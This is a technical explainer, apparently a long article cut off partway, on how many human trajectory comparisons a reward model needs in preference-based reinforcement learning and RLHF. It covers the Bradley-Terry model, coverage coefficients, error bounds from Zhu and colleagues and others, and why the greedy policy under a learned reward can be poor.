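# How many human comparisons of trajectories a reward model needs, and what the data must cover

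## Learning a reward from comparisons: the setting and its terms

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act when nobody can write a formula for how well it is doing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives a number, called the reward, after each step, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects more reward. In the preference-based version, a person watches two recorded stretches of behaviour and says which is better. A statistical procedure fits a reward model to many such answers, and an optimiser then searches for behaviour that the model scores highly. Developers of language models use the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

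Each comparison takes human time, so the number needed matters. The choice of behaviours to compare also matters, because a reward model fitted to comparisons of cautious behaviour may be badly wrong about reckless behaviour, and how well it fits those comparisons will not reveal the mistake.

### States, actions, policies and returns

Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee down a corridor. At each step it is in some state (its position and the level of the coffee) and takes one of two actions, "fast" or "slow". The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "slow with probability 0.9 near a door, otherwise fast". One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. When all trajectories have the same number of steps, that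 number is the horizon, H.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for every fast step, 0 for every slow step, and a further −3 for a spill. With H = 4, a trajectory of two fast and two slow steps without a spill has a return, or sum of rewards, of 2. Four fast steps with one spill give a return of 1. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average return of the trajectories it produces, and the best policy is the one with the highest value. In the preference-based setting, the learner sees none of these numbers, only the two trajectories and a person's judgment that the first was better.

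Some rewards can't be split into steps, as when a grader gives a finished text a single score. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by defining the reward on entire trajectories, with the sum of per-step rewards as a special case.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from answers one needs an assumption about how people produce them. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a trajectory depends only on the difference in returns. Write R(τ) for the return of trajectory τ. Then

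P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = exp R(τ₁) / [exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₀)] = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₀)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For the two robot trajectories above the difference is 1, so about 73 people in 100 would prefer the one without the spill.

| Return difference | Probability of preferring the better trajectory | Slope of the sigmoid | One over the slope |
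|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 150 |

The last two columns help show how many answers are needed. Where the curve is flat, a large change in the return difference barely changes the probability of each answer. An error of 0.001 in the estimated probability corresponds to an error in the return difference of about 0.004 near 0 and about 0.15 near 5. The slope constant is one over the smallest slope on the possible range of return differences, and it multiplies the error bounds.

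Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952 as a method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Elo chess ratings use the same idea, converting the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that most theoretical work on ranking gave each item its own separate score. A second line of research, on "dueling bandits", studied a learner that repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins, and tries to lose as little as possible while learning. A bandit is a decision problem with a single step, and around 2020 several groups extended this work to problems with many steps.

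*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method prominent. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, taking three to five seconds per answer. The robot tasks used 700 human answers each. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using short clips, the team collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. The plain Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for people's occasional mistakes on obvious choices, so the team assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps the preference probability at 0.95. These experiments showed that certain numbers of answers worked on particular tasks. Theorems on how many answers suffice when the data are fixed in advance date from 2023, beginning with Zhu and colleagues for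 linear rewards and Zhan and colleagues for general ones.

### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

The maximum likelihood estimate is the reward model, within a chosen class, under which the recorded answers are most probable. If τ⁺ is the trajectory a person preferred and τ⁻ the other one, the procedure maximises the sum over all comparisons of

log σ(R̂(τ⁺) − R̂(τ⁻)),

where R̂ is the return that the candidate model predicts. If people compare the same two trajectories 100 times and prefer the first 73 times, the estimated difference is log(73/27), or 0.99. If all 100 answers favour the first, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows and no finite maximum exists. The theorems therefore assume a known limit on the size of returns.

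In the linear case, a feature vector of d numbers describes each state-action pair, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights θ. A trajectory's feature vector is the sum of the feature vectors of its steps, so its predicted return is the inner product of θ with that sum. The likelihood of a comparison depends on the two trajectories only through the difference between their feature vectors. Fitting the reward is therefore ordinary logistic regression with that difference as the input, the answer as the binary outcome, and no intercept. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues take the features from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, hold them fixed, and fit only θ.

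Each of the robot's trajectories has two features, its number of fast steps and its number of spills. The two trajectories have feature vectors (2, 0) and (4, 1), with difference (−2, −1). The true weights (1, −3) give a return difference of 1, but so do the weights (0, −1), which give speed no value. Repeating this comparison therefore cannot distinguish the two weight vectors, no matter how many times it is done. The comparison covariance matrix, the average outer product of the feature differences, shows which directions in weight space the comparisons provide information about.

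### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to the return of every trajectory leaves every difference in return, and therefore every preference probability, unchanged, so even infinitely many answers could not reveal the constant. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, since the values of all policies shift by the same amount, but it does require a convention for fixing the constant. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to have mean zero. Zhan and colleagues measure each policy's value against the average return of a fixed reference distribution of trajectories, so the constant cancels.

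The rewards of individual steps are even less certain. Adding 1 to the reward of every action at the first step and subtracting 1 from the reward of every action at the second leaves all returns unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that even with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to shifts between earlier and later steps that change all returns by the same amount, and up to arbitrary values on transitions that can never occur. If people can also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, the comparisons rule out these shifts.

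Their analysis implies that noisy answers carry more information than perfect ones. Suppose three trajectories have returns 0, 1 and 3. A person who never errs would rank them the same way if the returns were 0, 1 and 1.5. But a policy that always earns 1 is worse than a coin flip between the other two trajectories in the first case, where the coin flip averages 1.5, and better in the second, where it averages 0.75. Under Bradley-Terry, the frequency of people's choices distinguishes the two cases, because they would prefer the top trajectory to the middle one 88% of the time in the first and 62% in the second. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. If people err in some other way, the fitted sizes of the differences may be wrong even where the order is right.

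### Counting the data

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons (or trajectories) that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys such bounds, most of which grow as 1/ε², so halving the tolerated error quadruples the data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) object to treating everything except ε as a constant, because doing so can hide a factor exponential in the horizon.

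The bounds usually assume realizability, meaning that the true reward lies in the class of reward models being fitted. Jiang and Xie show that the corresponding assumption is often too weak when a learner estimates long-run values, because each regression's target includes the previous estimate and the process can diverge even with infinite data. Reward fitting avoids this problem because its targets are human answers, which don't change as the model is fitted.

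Data collection can be offline or online. An offline learner receives a fixed set of trajectories and answers. An online learner runs its current policy to gather new trajectories and may ask people to compare them, as Christiano and colleagues did. Offline learning suits cases where answers are slow to arrive or experiments are risky, but the learner cannot collect more data to fill any gaps.

### Coverage

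Coverage is the degree to which the data distribution includes what a given policy does. Let μ be the distribution of recorded trajectories. The per-step coverage coefficient of a policy π is the largest value, over steps h, states s and actions a, of

(probability that π is in s and takes a at step h) / (probability of the same event under μ).

The whole-trajectory coverage coefficient is the largest value, over complete trajectories τ, of

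(probability of τ under π) / (probability of τ under μ).

Either is infinite if the policy does something that the data never contain.

Jiang and Xie use an example with one state and two actions. For the robot, this means that it can go fast or slow at each step and nothing else changes. In the data, a fair coin picks the action at each step, while the policy under study always goes fast. The robot goes fast half the time at each step in the data, so the per-step coefficient is 1/(1/2) = 2 for any horizon H. The all-fast trajectory has probability 1/2ᴴ in the data, so the whole-trajectory coefficient is 2ᴴ, which is 1,024 for ten steps and over a million for twenty.

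The gap can be wider. Let H = 2, and let half the recordings be fast-then-slow and half slow-then-fast. The per-step coefficient of the always-fast policy is again 2, but the whole-trajectory coefficient is infinite because no recording shows two fast steps in a row. Zhan and colleagues use a longer version of this example in one of their proofs. The per-step coefficient can never exceed the whole-trajectory coefficient. As Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) note in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, the probability of visiting a state-action pair is a sum over the trajectories through it, and a ratio of two such sums cannot exceed the largest ratio of their terms. For a language model that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the distinction almost disappears, because the state is the text so far and the last state contains the entire trajectory.

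Both coefficients are defined for a particular policy. Data have single-policy coverage if they cover one target policy, usually the best one, and all-policy coverage if they cover every policy the learner might output. If all recordings come from the always-fast robot, the always-fast policy has a coefficient of 1 and the always-slow policy has an infinite one, so the data have single-policy coverage for the always-fast policy but lack all-policy coverage. Single-policy coverage is enough for some algorithms that use pessimism, which means evaluating each policy with the least favourable reward model consistent with the data.

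*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that *coverability* is the smallest all-policy coefficient that any offline data distribution could attain. In the one-state example, per-step coverability is 2, because any split other than half and half leaves one action with less than half the data. Whole-trajectory coverability is 2ᴴ, because each of the 2ᴴ trajectories has some policy that follows it with certainty, and no data distribution can give every trajectory more than a 1/2ᴴ share.

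### Three errors

In this literature, "error" can refer to three different quantities. Parameter error is the distance between the estimated and true weights. Return-difference error is the average squared gap between predicted and true return differences, over pairs of trajectories from a stated distribution. Policy error is J(π⋆) − J(π̂), the value lost by using the learned policy π̂ instead of π⋆, the best policy under the true reward.

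A reward model can have zero return-difference error on its data and still have a large parameter error, with or without any policy error. Suppose three routes A, B and C have true returns 3, 2 and 0, the reward model has one free number for each route, and people compare only B with C. With enough answers, the model predicts the difference between B and C correctly, so the return-difference error on the data is zero. If we fix C's number at 0 by convention, the comparisons still don't constrain A's number. If A's number is 30, the parameter error is 27, but the policy error is zero because the optimiser picks A, the best route. If it is −30, the optimiser picks B and loses 1.

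A short argument, which Jia and colleagues use, connects return-difference error to policy error. Let Ĵ be the value of a policy under the learned reward, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises it. Then Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, and subtracting it can only make the policy error look larger:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π⋆) − J(π̂)] − [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)].

The right-hand side is the average error in the predicted return difference between a trajectory of π⋆ and one of π̂. The unknown constant has cancelled, and the inequality does not require the weights themselves to be right.

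Fitting the reward model controls this error on pairs from the data, but the inequality involves the error on pairs from the two policies. Coverage relates the two errors. If no pair is more than C times as likely under the policies as in the data, the mean squared error under the policies is at most C times that on the data. If the mean squared error on the data is 0.01 and C = 4, then it is at most 0.04 under the policies, and the policy error is at most the square root of that, 0.2. With C = 1,024, the same fit guarantees only that the policy error is at most 3.2.

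## Linear rewards: how the comparison data set the error of the estimate

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, we have fairly exact results on how far the estimated weights may be from the true ones. The distance depends on which pairs people compared as well as how many, so even ten thousand comparisons can leave one weight almost unknown while determining another almost exactly.

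### The error bound

Take a single step, where a person sees one state and two actions, such as a prompt and two responses. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the feature vector of one option minus that of the other. In this notation, the comparison covariance matrix is

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n.

Suppose that people answer independently according to the Bradley-Terry model, that every feature vector has length at most L, and that the true weight vector θ⋆ has length at most B. The estimate θ̂ maximises the likelihood among weight vectors within the same limit. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues then states that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

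‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √( κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB² ).

Here κ is the slope constant, I is the identity matrix, C is an unspecified constant, and ‖v‖_M is √(vᵀMv). The compared pairs are fixed in the lemma, so the probability is only over the randomness in people's answers.

With λ = 0, ‖v‖_Σ² is the average of (v·xᵢ)² over the compared pairs, so the left-hand side of the lemma's bound is the root-mean-square error in the predicted return differences on those pairs. The lemma bounds this error directly, but how tightly it bounds the parameter error depends on the matrix in the norm.

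The number of comparisons needed for a fixed error grows in proportion to the number of features d. Raising the confidence level 1 − δ takes few extra comparisons. With 100 features, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises d + log(1/δ) from 103 to 107, which means about 4% more comparisons.

The regularisation parameter λ is used in the norm, not as a penalty in the fit. It makes the matrix invertible for later calculations but adds λB² under the root. If Σ is already invertible, λ can be zero. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = κ²(d + log(1/δ))/(B²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal and so increases the bound by a factor of only √2.

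### Why the bound holds

Write Δ for θ̂ − θ⋆ and ℓ for the average negative log-likelihood, the quantity that the fit minimises. The proof begins with the curvature of ℓ. The second derivative of each term is the slope of the sigmoid at θ·xᵢ, multiplied by xᵢxᵢᵀ. Since the slope is never below 1/κ on the possible range, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is at least Σ/κ in every direction. This property is called strong convexity, and it means that ℓ rises at least as fast as a parabola:

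ℓ(θ⋆ + Δ) − ℓ(θ⋆) − ∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ ≥ ‖Δ‖²_Σ / (2κ).

The estimate has the lowest loss of all permitted weight vectors, so ℓ(θ⋆ + Δ) is at most ℓ(θ⋆), and

‖Δ‖²_Σ / (2κ) ≤ −∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ.

With unlimited data, the gradient at the true weights would be zero, so Δ would also be zero in every direction the data give information about. With n answers, chance makes the gradient slightly different from zero, and the next step is to bound its size.

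The negative gradient at θ⋆ is the average of Vᵢxᵢ, where Vᵢ is the answer (1 or 0) minus its true probability. Each Vᵢ has mean zero. Zhu and colleagues measure the gradient in the norm defined by Σ⁻¹. The squared norm is VᵀMV, where M = XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ/n² and X is the matrix with rows xᵢ. The diagonal entries of M add up to d/n, and the variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 1/4, so the average of VᵀMV is at most d/(4n). By a standard concentration inequality, VᵀMV is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't depend on the spread of the comparisons, because the gradient is small in directions with few comparisons and Σ⁻¹ scales it back up.

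It remains to combine the two steps. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, −∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ is at most ‖∇ℓ(θ⋆)‖_{Σ⁻¹} times ‖Δ‖_Σ. Dividing both sides by ‖Δ‖_Σ leaves

‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ 2κ · ‖∇ℓ(θ⋆)‖_{Σ⁻¹},

which is the lemma with λ = 0. For positive λ, one adds λ‖Δ‖² to both sides. Two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so the added term is at most 4λB², and solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives the stated bound.

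### Whole trajectories

For trajectories, the proof is the same except that xᵢ is the summed features of one trajectory minus those of the other. The statement of the trajectory lemma has d·log(1/δ), but its proof gives the smaller d + log(1/δ). Zhu and colleagues assume that both trajectories start in the same state and have the same fixed number of steps, so random lengths need a separate argument.

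Because only the feature sums matter, comparing two trajectories with the same sums gives no information about the weights. For example, the coffee-carrying robot's features are fast steps and spills, so fast-then-slow and slow-then-fast have the same feature vector. Their difference is (0, 0), so the model gives each answer probability 1/2 whatever the weights are.

Zhu and colleagues also consider a person who compares two actions in the same state by the return each would bring if the robot acted optimally afterwards. If this return is linear in the features, the single-step bound applies unchanged to its weights.

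### A direction with few comparisons

Suppose people make 10,000 comparisons for the robot. In 9,900 of them the trajectories differ by one fast step, and in the other 100 they differ by one spill. The feature differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the matrix is diag(0.99, 0.01). If E is the bound on ‖Δ‖_Σ, then

0.99 Δ₁² + 0.01 Δ₂² ≤ E².

The error in the speed weight, Δ₁, can be at most 1.005E, while the error in the spill weight, Δ₂, can reach 10E.

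| Comparisons about speed / spills | Matrix | Largest error, speed | Largest error, spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 / 100 | diag(0.99, 0.01) | 1.005E | 10E |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | diag(0.5, 0.5) | 1.41E | 1.41E |
| 10,000 / 0 | diag(1, 0) | E | no limit from the data |

In this example we can also check the ratio by estimating the two weights separately. For k answers about one return difference, the usual large-sample standard error is 1/√(ks), where s is the slope of the sigmoid at that difference. Near a difference of 0 the slope is 1/4, so the standard errors are 2/√9,900 = 0.02 for speed and 2/√100 = 0.2 for spills, which is again a ratio of about ten.

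To make the spill weight as accurate as the speed weight is now, the developers would need 990,000 comparisons in the old proportions, or 9,800 more that are all about spills.

For any new pair of trajectories with feature difference z, the error in the predicted return difference is at most E times ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}. The norm ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} is 1.005 for a pair that differs by one fast step and 10 for a pair that differs by one spill. A test on more pairs from the old mixture would barely detect an error in the spill weight. An error of 2 would add only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 to the mean squared error, but it could cause an optimiser to choose badly between policies that spill at different rates.

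### Directions that no comparison informs

The smallest eigenvalue of Σ measures how well the comparisons cover the weakest direction, which may combine several features. In the earlier example of one repeated comparison, with feature difference (−2, −1), Σ has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Both features differ between the two trajectories, yet Σ maps the vector (1, −2) to zero. That vector is the difference between the true weights (1, −3) and the weights (0, −1), which the comparison cannot distinguish from them.

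A few comparisons of another kind make the matrix invertible, but its smallest eigenvalue is still close to zero. If one comparison in a hundred is about a single fast step, that eigenvalue is 0.002, and the error in the direction the data cover least can be about 22E.

Adding λ to the matrix provides no new information. Along a direction that Σ maps to zero, the bound on the squared error is at least C²B² for every n. Up to the constant, this is no tighter than the bound that already follows from assuming the weights have length at most B.

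Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, apply a similar analysis to scores instead of comparisons. A person gives one trajectory a score from 0 to K − 1. Each score level has its own weight vector, and the probability of a score is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of its weights and the trajectory's features. Their bound is on ordinary Euclidean distance and has the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix in the denominator. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues would give the square root of that eigenvalue instead, so an eigenvalue of 0.01 produces a factor of 100 in the bound for scores, compared with 10 from the lemma.

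The result also has a gap, because Elahi and colleagues assume that a singular matrix is invertible. Adding the same vector to all K weight vectors leaves every score probability unchanged, so the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is always zero. One fix would be to require the K weight vectors to sum to zero and use the smallest eigenvalue that remains.

### Comparing separate items

The same difficulty arises in the oldest version of the problem, in which each of d items has its own score and the items share no features. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gave matching upper and lower bounds for this case. Zhu and colleagues obtained Lemma 3.1 by extending the upper bound to arbitrary features.

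Each feature difference now has a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The data form a graph with a dot for each item and a line between each pair that people compared. Σ is this graph's Laplacian matrix, with each line weighted by how often people compared that pair. It maps the vector of ones to zero because raising all scores equally changes no comparison, so Shah and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero. The graph must also be connected. If people compare films with films and books with books but never a film with a book, the data don't determine how the films' scores compare with the books' scores.

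The squared error in the norm of Σ is of order d/n for every connected graph, with constants that depend on the range of the scores. Once n is large enough, no estimator can improve on this rate. This is because the statistical distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the answers produced by two score vectors is at most a constant times n‖Δ‖²_Σ, where Δ is now the difference between the vectors. When this quantity is small, the two vectors produce nearly the same answers, and no procedure can tell them apart reliably. Shah and colleagues prove the lower bound by constructing a large set of score vectors that are hard to distinguish.

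The Euclidean error does depend on the graph. Its square is at most of order d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ apart from the zero eigenvalue whose eigenvector is the vector of ones. The following figures come from applying the large-sample formula to ten items with nearly equal scores and 900 comparisons spread evenly over the chosen pairs.

| Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | λ₂ | Standard error for the two items hardest to compare |
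|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 20 | 0.222 | 0.20 |
| One central item with each of the others | 100 | 0.111 | 0.28 |
| All pairs within two groups of five, plus one pair across | 43 | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| A chain, each item with the next | 100 | 0.011 | 0.60 |

In the chain, the estimated difference between the first and last items is a sum of nine estimates, so their errors accumulate. With a central item, the estimated difference between any two other items is a sum of two estimates. In the design with two groups, every estimated difference between items in different groups depends on the 43 answers about a single pair.

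The gap widens as the number of items grows. Comparing all pairs, or comparing every item with one central item, gives a squared error of order d²/n, which is the best possible. For the chain and the two groups, Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error lies between order d³/n and order d⁴/n. In their simulations, which averaged 40 trials per setting, the all-pairs and central-item designs had the lowest errors, and the chain and the two groups had the highest.

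They also asked whether people should give numerical scores instead of comparing. The error depends on d and n in the same way for both, even though a score seems to carry more information than one yes-or-no answer. Which is better therefore depends on how noisy people are at each task.

Shared features can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Scoring 10,000 responses separately means learning 10,000 numbers, and the score of any response that nobody compares stays unknown. A model with 50 features has 50 numbers to learn, and it can predict the reward of a new response if the comparisons give information about that response's direction in feature space. This requires the reward to be linear in the features, which separate scoring does not assume.

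### The slope constant

The slope of the sigmoid at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and one over this is 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ. The expression grows as x moves away from 0, so if return differences range from −r to r, the slope constant is

κ(r) = 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ.

The constant is about 9.5 at r = 2 and 22,000 at r = 10. It is close to the average number of answers one must collect before someone prefers the worse trajectory, which happens about once in 8 answers at r = 2 and once in 22,000 at r = 10. Without such answers, the data cannot show whether a difference in reward is large or enormous.

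The error bound is proportional to κ, so the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given error is proportional to κ². Raising r from 2 to 10 multiplies that number by more than five million. Some limit on the range of scores is necessary, because Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is infinite without one.

Because κ is so steep, it matters whether a paper limits the features of each option or the difference between two options' features. If every feature vector has length at most L and the weights have length at most B, each reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by 2LB. The statement of Lemma 3.1 uses κ(LB), but its proof uses κ(2LB), which is correct under the stated assumptions. The conference version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues also uses κ(LB) in the statement. For LB = 5, κ(LB) is 150 and κ(2LB) is 22,000, and the required numbers of comparisons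 differ by a factor of about 21,000. κ(LB) would be correct if L were a limit on feature differences.

For trajectories of H steps, the range grows to 2HLB. With LB = 1/2, κ is 9.5 for two steps and 22,000 for ten. The printed trajectory lemma omits the term exp(2HLB) and gives 2 + exp(−2HLB). This cannot be right, because it never exceeds 3, while one over the sigmoid's slope is always at least 4. The proof includes all three terms.

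A more recent analysis takes the constant from the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write ζ for the smallest slope that any permitted weight vector gives on the pairs people actually compared, and α for the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For linear rewards their bound is

‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ (λ + α)/(αζ) · √( (d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n ).

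If the longest feature difference in the data has length x_max, then 1/ζ = κ(B·x_max). Pairs that nobody compared don't affect this constant, but a single very lopsided pair in the data can set it for the whole dataset.

| Source | Quantity with an assumed limit | Slope constant |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Each item's score, at most B in size | based on differences up to 2B |
| Zhu and colleagues, one step | Length of each feature vector (L) and of the weights (B) | κ(LB) in the statement, κ(2LB) in the proof |
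| Zhu and colleagues, H steps | The same, at each step | κ(2HLB) in the proof |
| Chen and colleagues | Each trajectory's return | 1/ζ, from the compared pairs |
| Elahi and colleagues | Length of a trajectory's whole feature vector (1) and of the weights (B) | 2·exp(4B) |

The horizon is missing from the last row because Elahi and colleagues scale the features of a complete trajectory to length at most 1. If the return grows with the number of steps, B must grow too, and the exponential dependence on the horizon reappears.

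For linear rewards, the bound of Chen and colleagues improves on Lemma 3.1 because it has no unspecified constant, so one can compute it. They call it tighter because, for a fixed positive λ, the term λB² in Lemma 3.1 remains however many answers people give. This objection is weak for linear rewards, since Zhu and colleagues let λ shrink as n grows, and Lemma 3.1 holds with λ = 0 when α > 0, which the new bound requires anyway. The improvement is larger for nonlinear rewards. Zhu and colleagues' bound for that case includes an error that never disappears, while the new one goes to zero if the data are informative enough and the permitted parameters are confined to a small enough region.

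The proof by Chen and colleagues omits a factor of 1/2 when it expands the loss, which by itself would double the linear bound, but it also treats the noise in the answers as twice as large as necessary. The two slips cancel, so the formula for linear rewards still holds.

For the robot's 10,000 comparisons, with weight vectors of length at most 2, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0, the formula gives ‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ 0.37. The estimated speed weight is then within 0.37 of its true value, and the spill weight within 3.7. The bound on the spill weight is nearly useless, because two vectors of length at most 2 can't be more than 4 apart anyway. To guarantee an error of at most 0.5 in each weight, the formula requires about 537,000 comparisons in the original proportions, or 10,700 split evenly. If the weight vectors could have length up to 10, it would require 57 billion comparisons even with an even split.

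These numbers are far larger than the statistical problem requires. The proof combines the curvature at the flattest part of the sigmoid with the noise at the steepest part, where answers are most random, but no single pair can have both. When the true return difference is 10, people almost always agree, and the variance of an answer is 1/22,000 instead of 1/4. The large-sample standard error then grows with √κ rather than κ. For true weights of 10 in both directions, about 176,000 comparisons split evenly between the directions would give each weight a standard error of 0.5. Later algorithms avoid much of the dependence on the slope constant, but the bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues retain all of it.

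### Rankings of several items

A person who has read two responses to a prompt can often rank a few more with little extra effort. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. The person picks an item as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49.

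One way to fit a reward to such data is to maximise the likelihood of the full rankings. The other, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT language model, splits each ranking of K items into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats every pair as a separate comparison. Splitting still leads to the right weights as the data grow, because each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model. But the pairs are not independent. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, A must come above C, and the split-pair method counts this third result as a new answer.

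Zhu and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods, with Σ now averaged over all pairs within each ranking. The full-ranking bound has a factor of K², or 81 for nine items, that the split-pair bound lacks, but they attribute this factor to a loose proof. For large n, the full-ranking estimate has the smaller variance. In their simulations, which used 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items with random three-dimensional features, both estimates converged. The full-ranking estimate had the lower error, and its advantage was greater with nine items.

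Shah and colleagues studied a simpler task, in which a person sees m items and picks only the best. If m is a small fixed number, the error depends on d and n in the same way as for pairs, and showing more items can change only the constant factor. Their analysis does not show which m is best, because people's choices become noisier with more options. They cite advice from psychology to show people no more than seven items.

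## Linear rewards: why the best policy under the estimate can be poor

A reward estimate that predicts the compared pairs well can still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.9 with a bandit that has one state and four actions. As the number of comparisons n grows, the error of the estimated weights shrinks to zero in the norm of Σ, the comparison covariance matrix. But the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward, has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

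### Four actions and one decisive answer

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is always zero, so the third weight doesn't affect any reward. It is included only so that the weights sum to zero, as the setup requires.

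The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ give information about the second weight, but only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about the first. Although a₃ is better by 1, a person following the Bradley-Terry model prefers a₂ with probability 0.27. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, so the fit increases that weight until the weight vector reaches its maximum length, 2 here. If the other answers put the second weight at its true value of 0.1, the estimate of the first weight is 1.36, while its true value is −1. The greedy policy then picks a₁, which has an estimated reward of 1.46 but a true reward of −0.9, 1 less than the true reward of a₄.

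This mistake adds little to the error measured in the norm of Σ, because only one of the n comparisons concerns the first weight. An error of 2.36 in that weight adds 2.36²/n to the mean squared error on the compared pairs, which is 0.0056 for 1,000 comparisons.

Whenever the first estimated weight is positive, a₁ ranks above a₄ and a₂ ranks above a₃, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. The printed proof covers only n > 500 and includes an unnecessary factor of 1/2, but a direct calculation extends the result to every n above 1. Very lopsided answers about a₁ and a₂ can push the second weight so high that the length limit forces the first below zero, but the probability of such answers never exceeds 2.1%, so the expected loss is always at least 0.26.

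Zhu and colleagues simulated this bandit with n from 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each n. Again, the error in the norm of Σ fell as n grew, but the greedy policy remained poor.

The example requires a pair whose share of the data shrinks as n grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) point out in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that if the proportions stay fixed and the comparisons connect all the actions, the estimate converges to the true rewards and the greedy policy's loss goes to zero. In the four-action bandit, collecting 11 answers about a₂ and a₃ instead of one would cut the chance of the mistake from 27% to about 5%. The theorem therefore describes what can go wrong at any given n, not a single dataset that stays misleading as it grows. It matters most when there are about as many features as comparisons, because some directions then have very few answers however large the dataset is.

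The 2024 paper also gives a version with three actions and no shared features. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and each comparison is between the first and third actions with probability 1/n. With probability about 0.37, exactly one comparison is between these two actions, and its answer is wrong with probability 0.27. When it is wrong, a fit with no limit on rewards places the third action infinitely far above the first. The greedy policy therefore earns 1 less than the best policy with probability at least 0.09.

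### The pessimistic algorithm

Zhu and colleagues use the same estimate but choose the policy differently. Let M = Σ + λI, and let f be the bound on the estimation error from Lemma 3.1. For a policy π, let z_π be its feature vector averaged over states, minus a fixed reference vector v. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Form the set of all permitted weight vectors θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ f. This confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, cut off where the weights would exceed their length limit. It is long in directions with few comparisons, and it contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
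2. For each policy π, find its lowest value over the ellipsoid, Ĵ(π) = min θ·z_π.
3. Return the policy with the highest Ĵ.

The minimum has a closed form. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (θ − θ̂)·z_π is never below −‖θ − θ̂‖_M times ‖z_π‖_{M⁻¹}, and some point on the ellipsoid's surface attains this bound. Hence

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·z_π − f · ‖z_π‖_{M⁻¹}.

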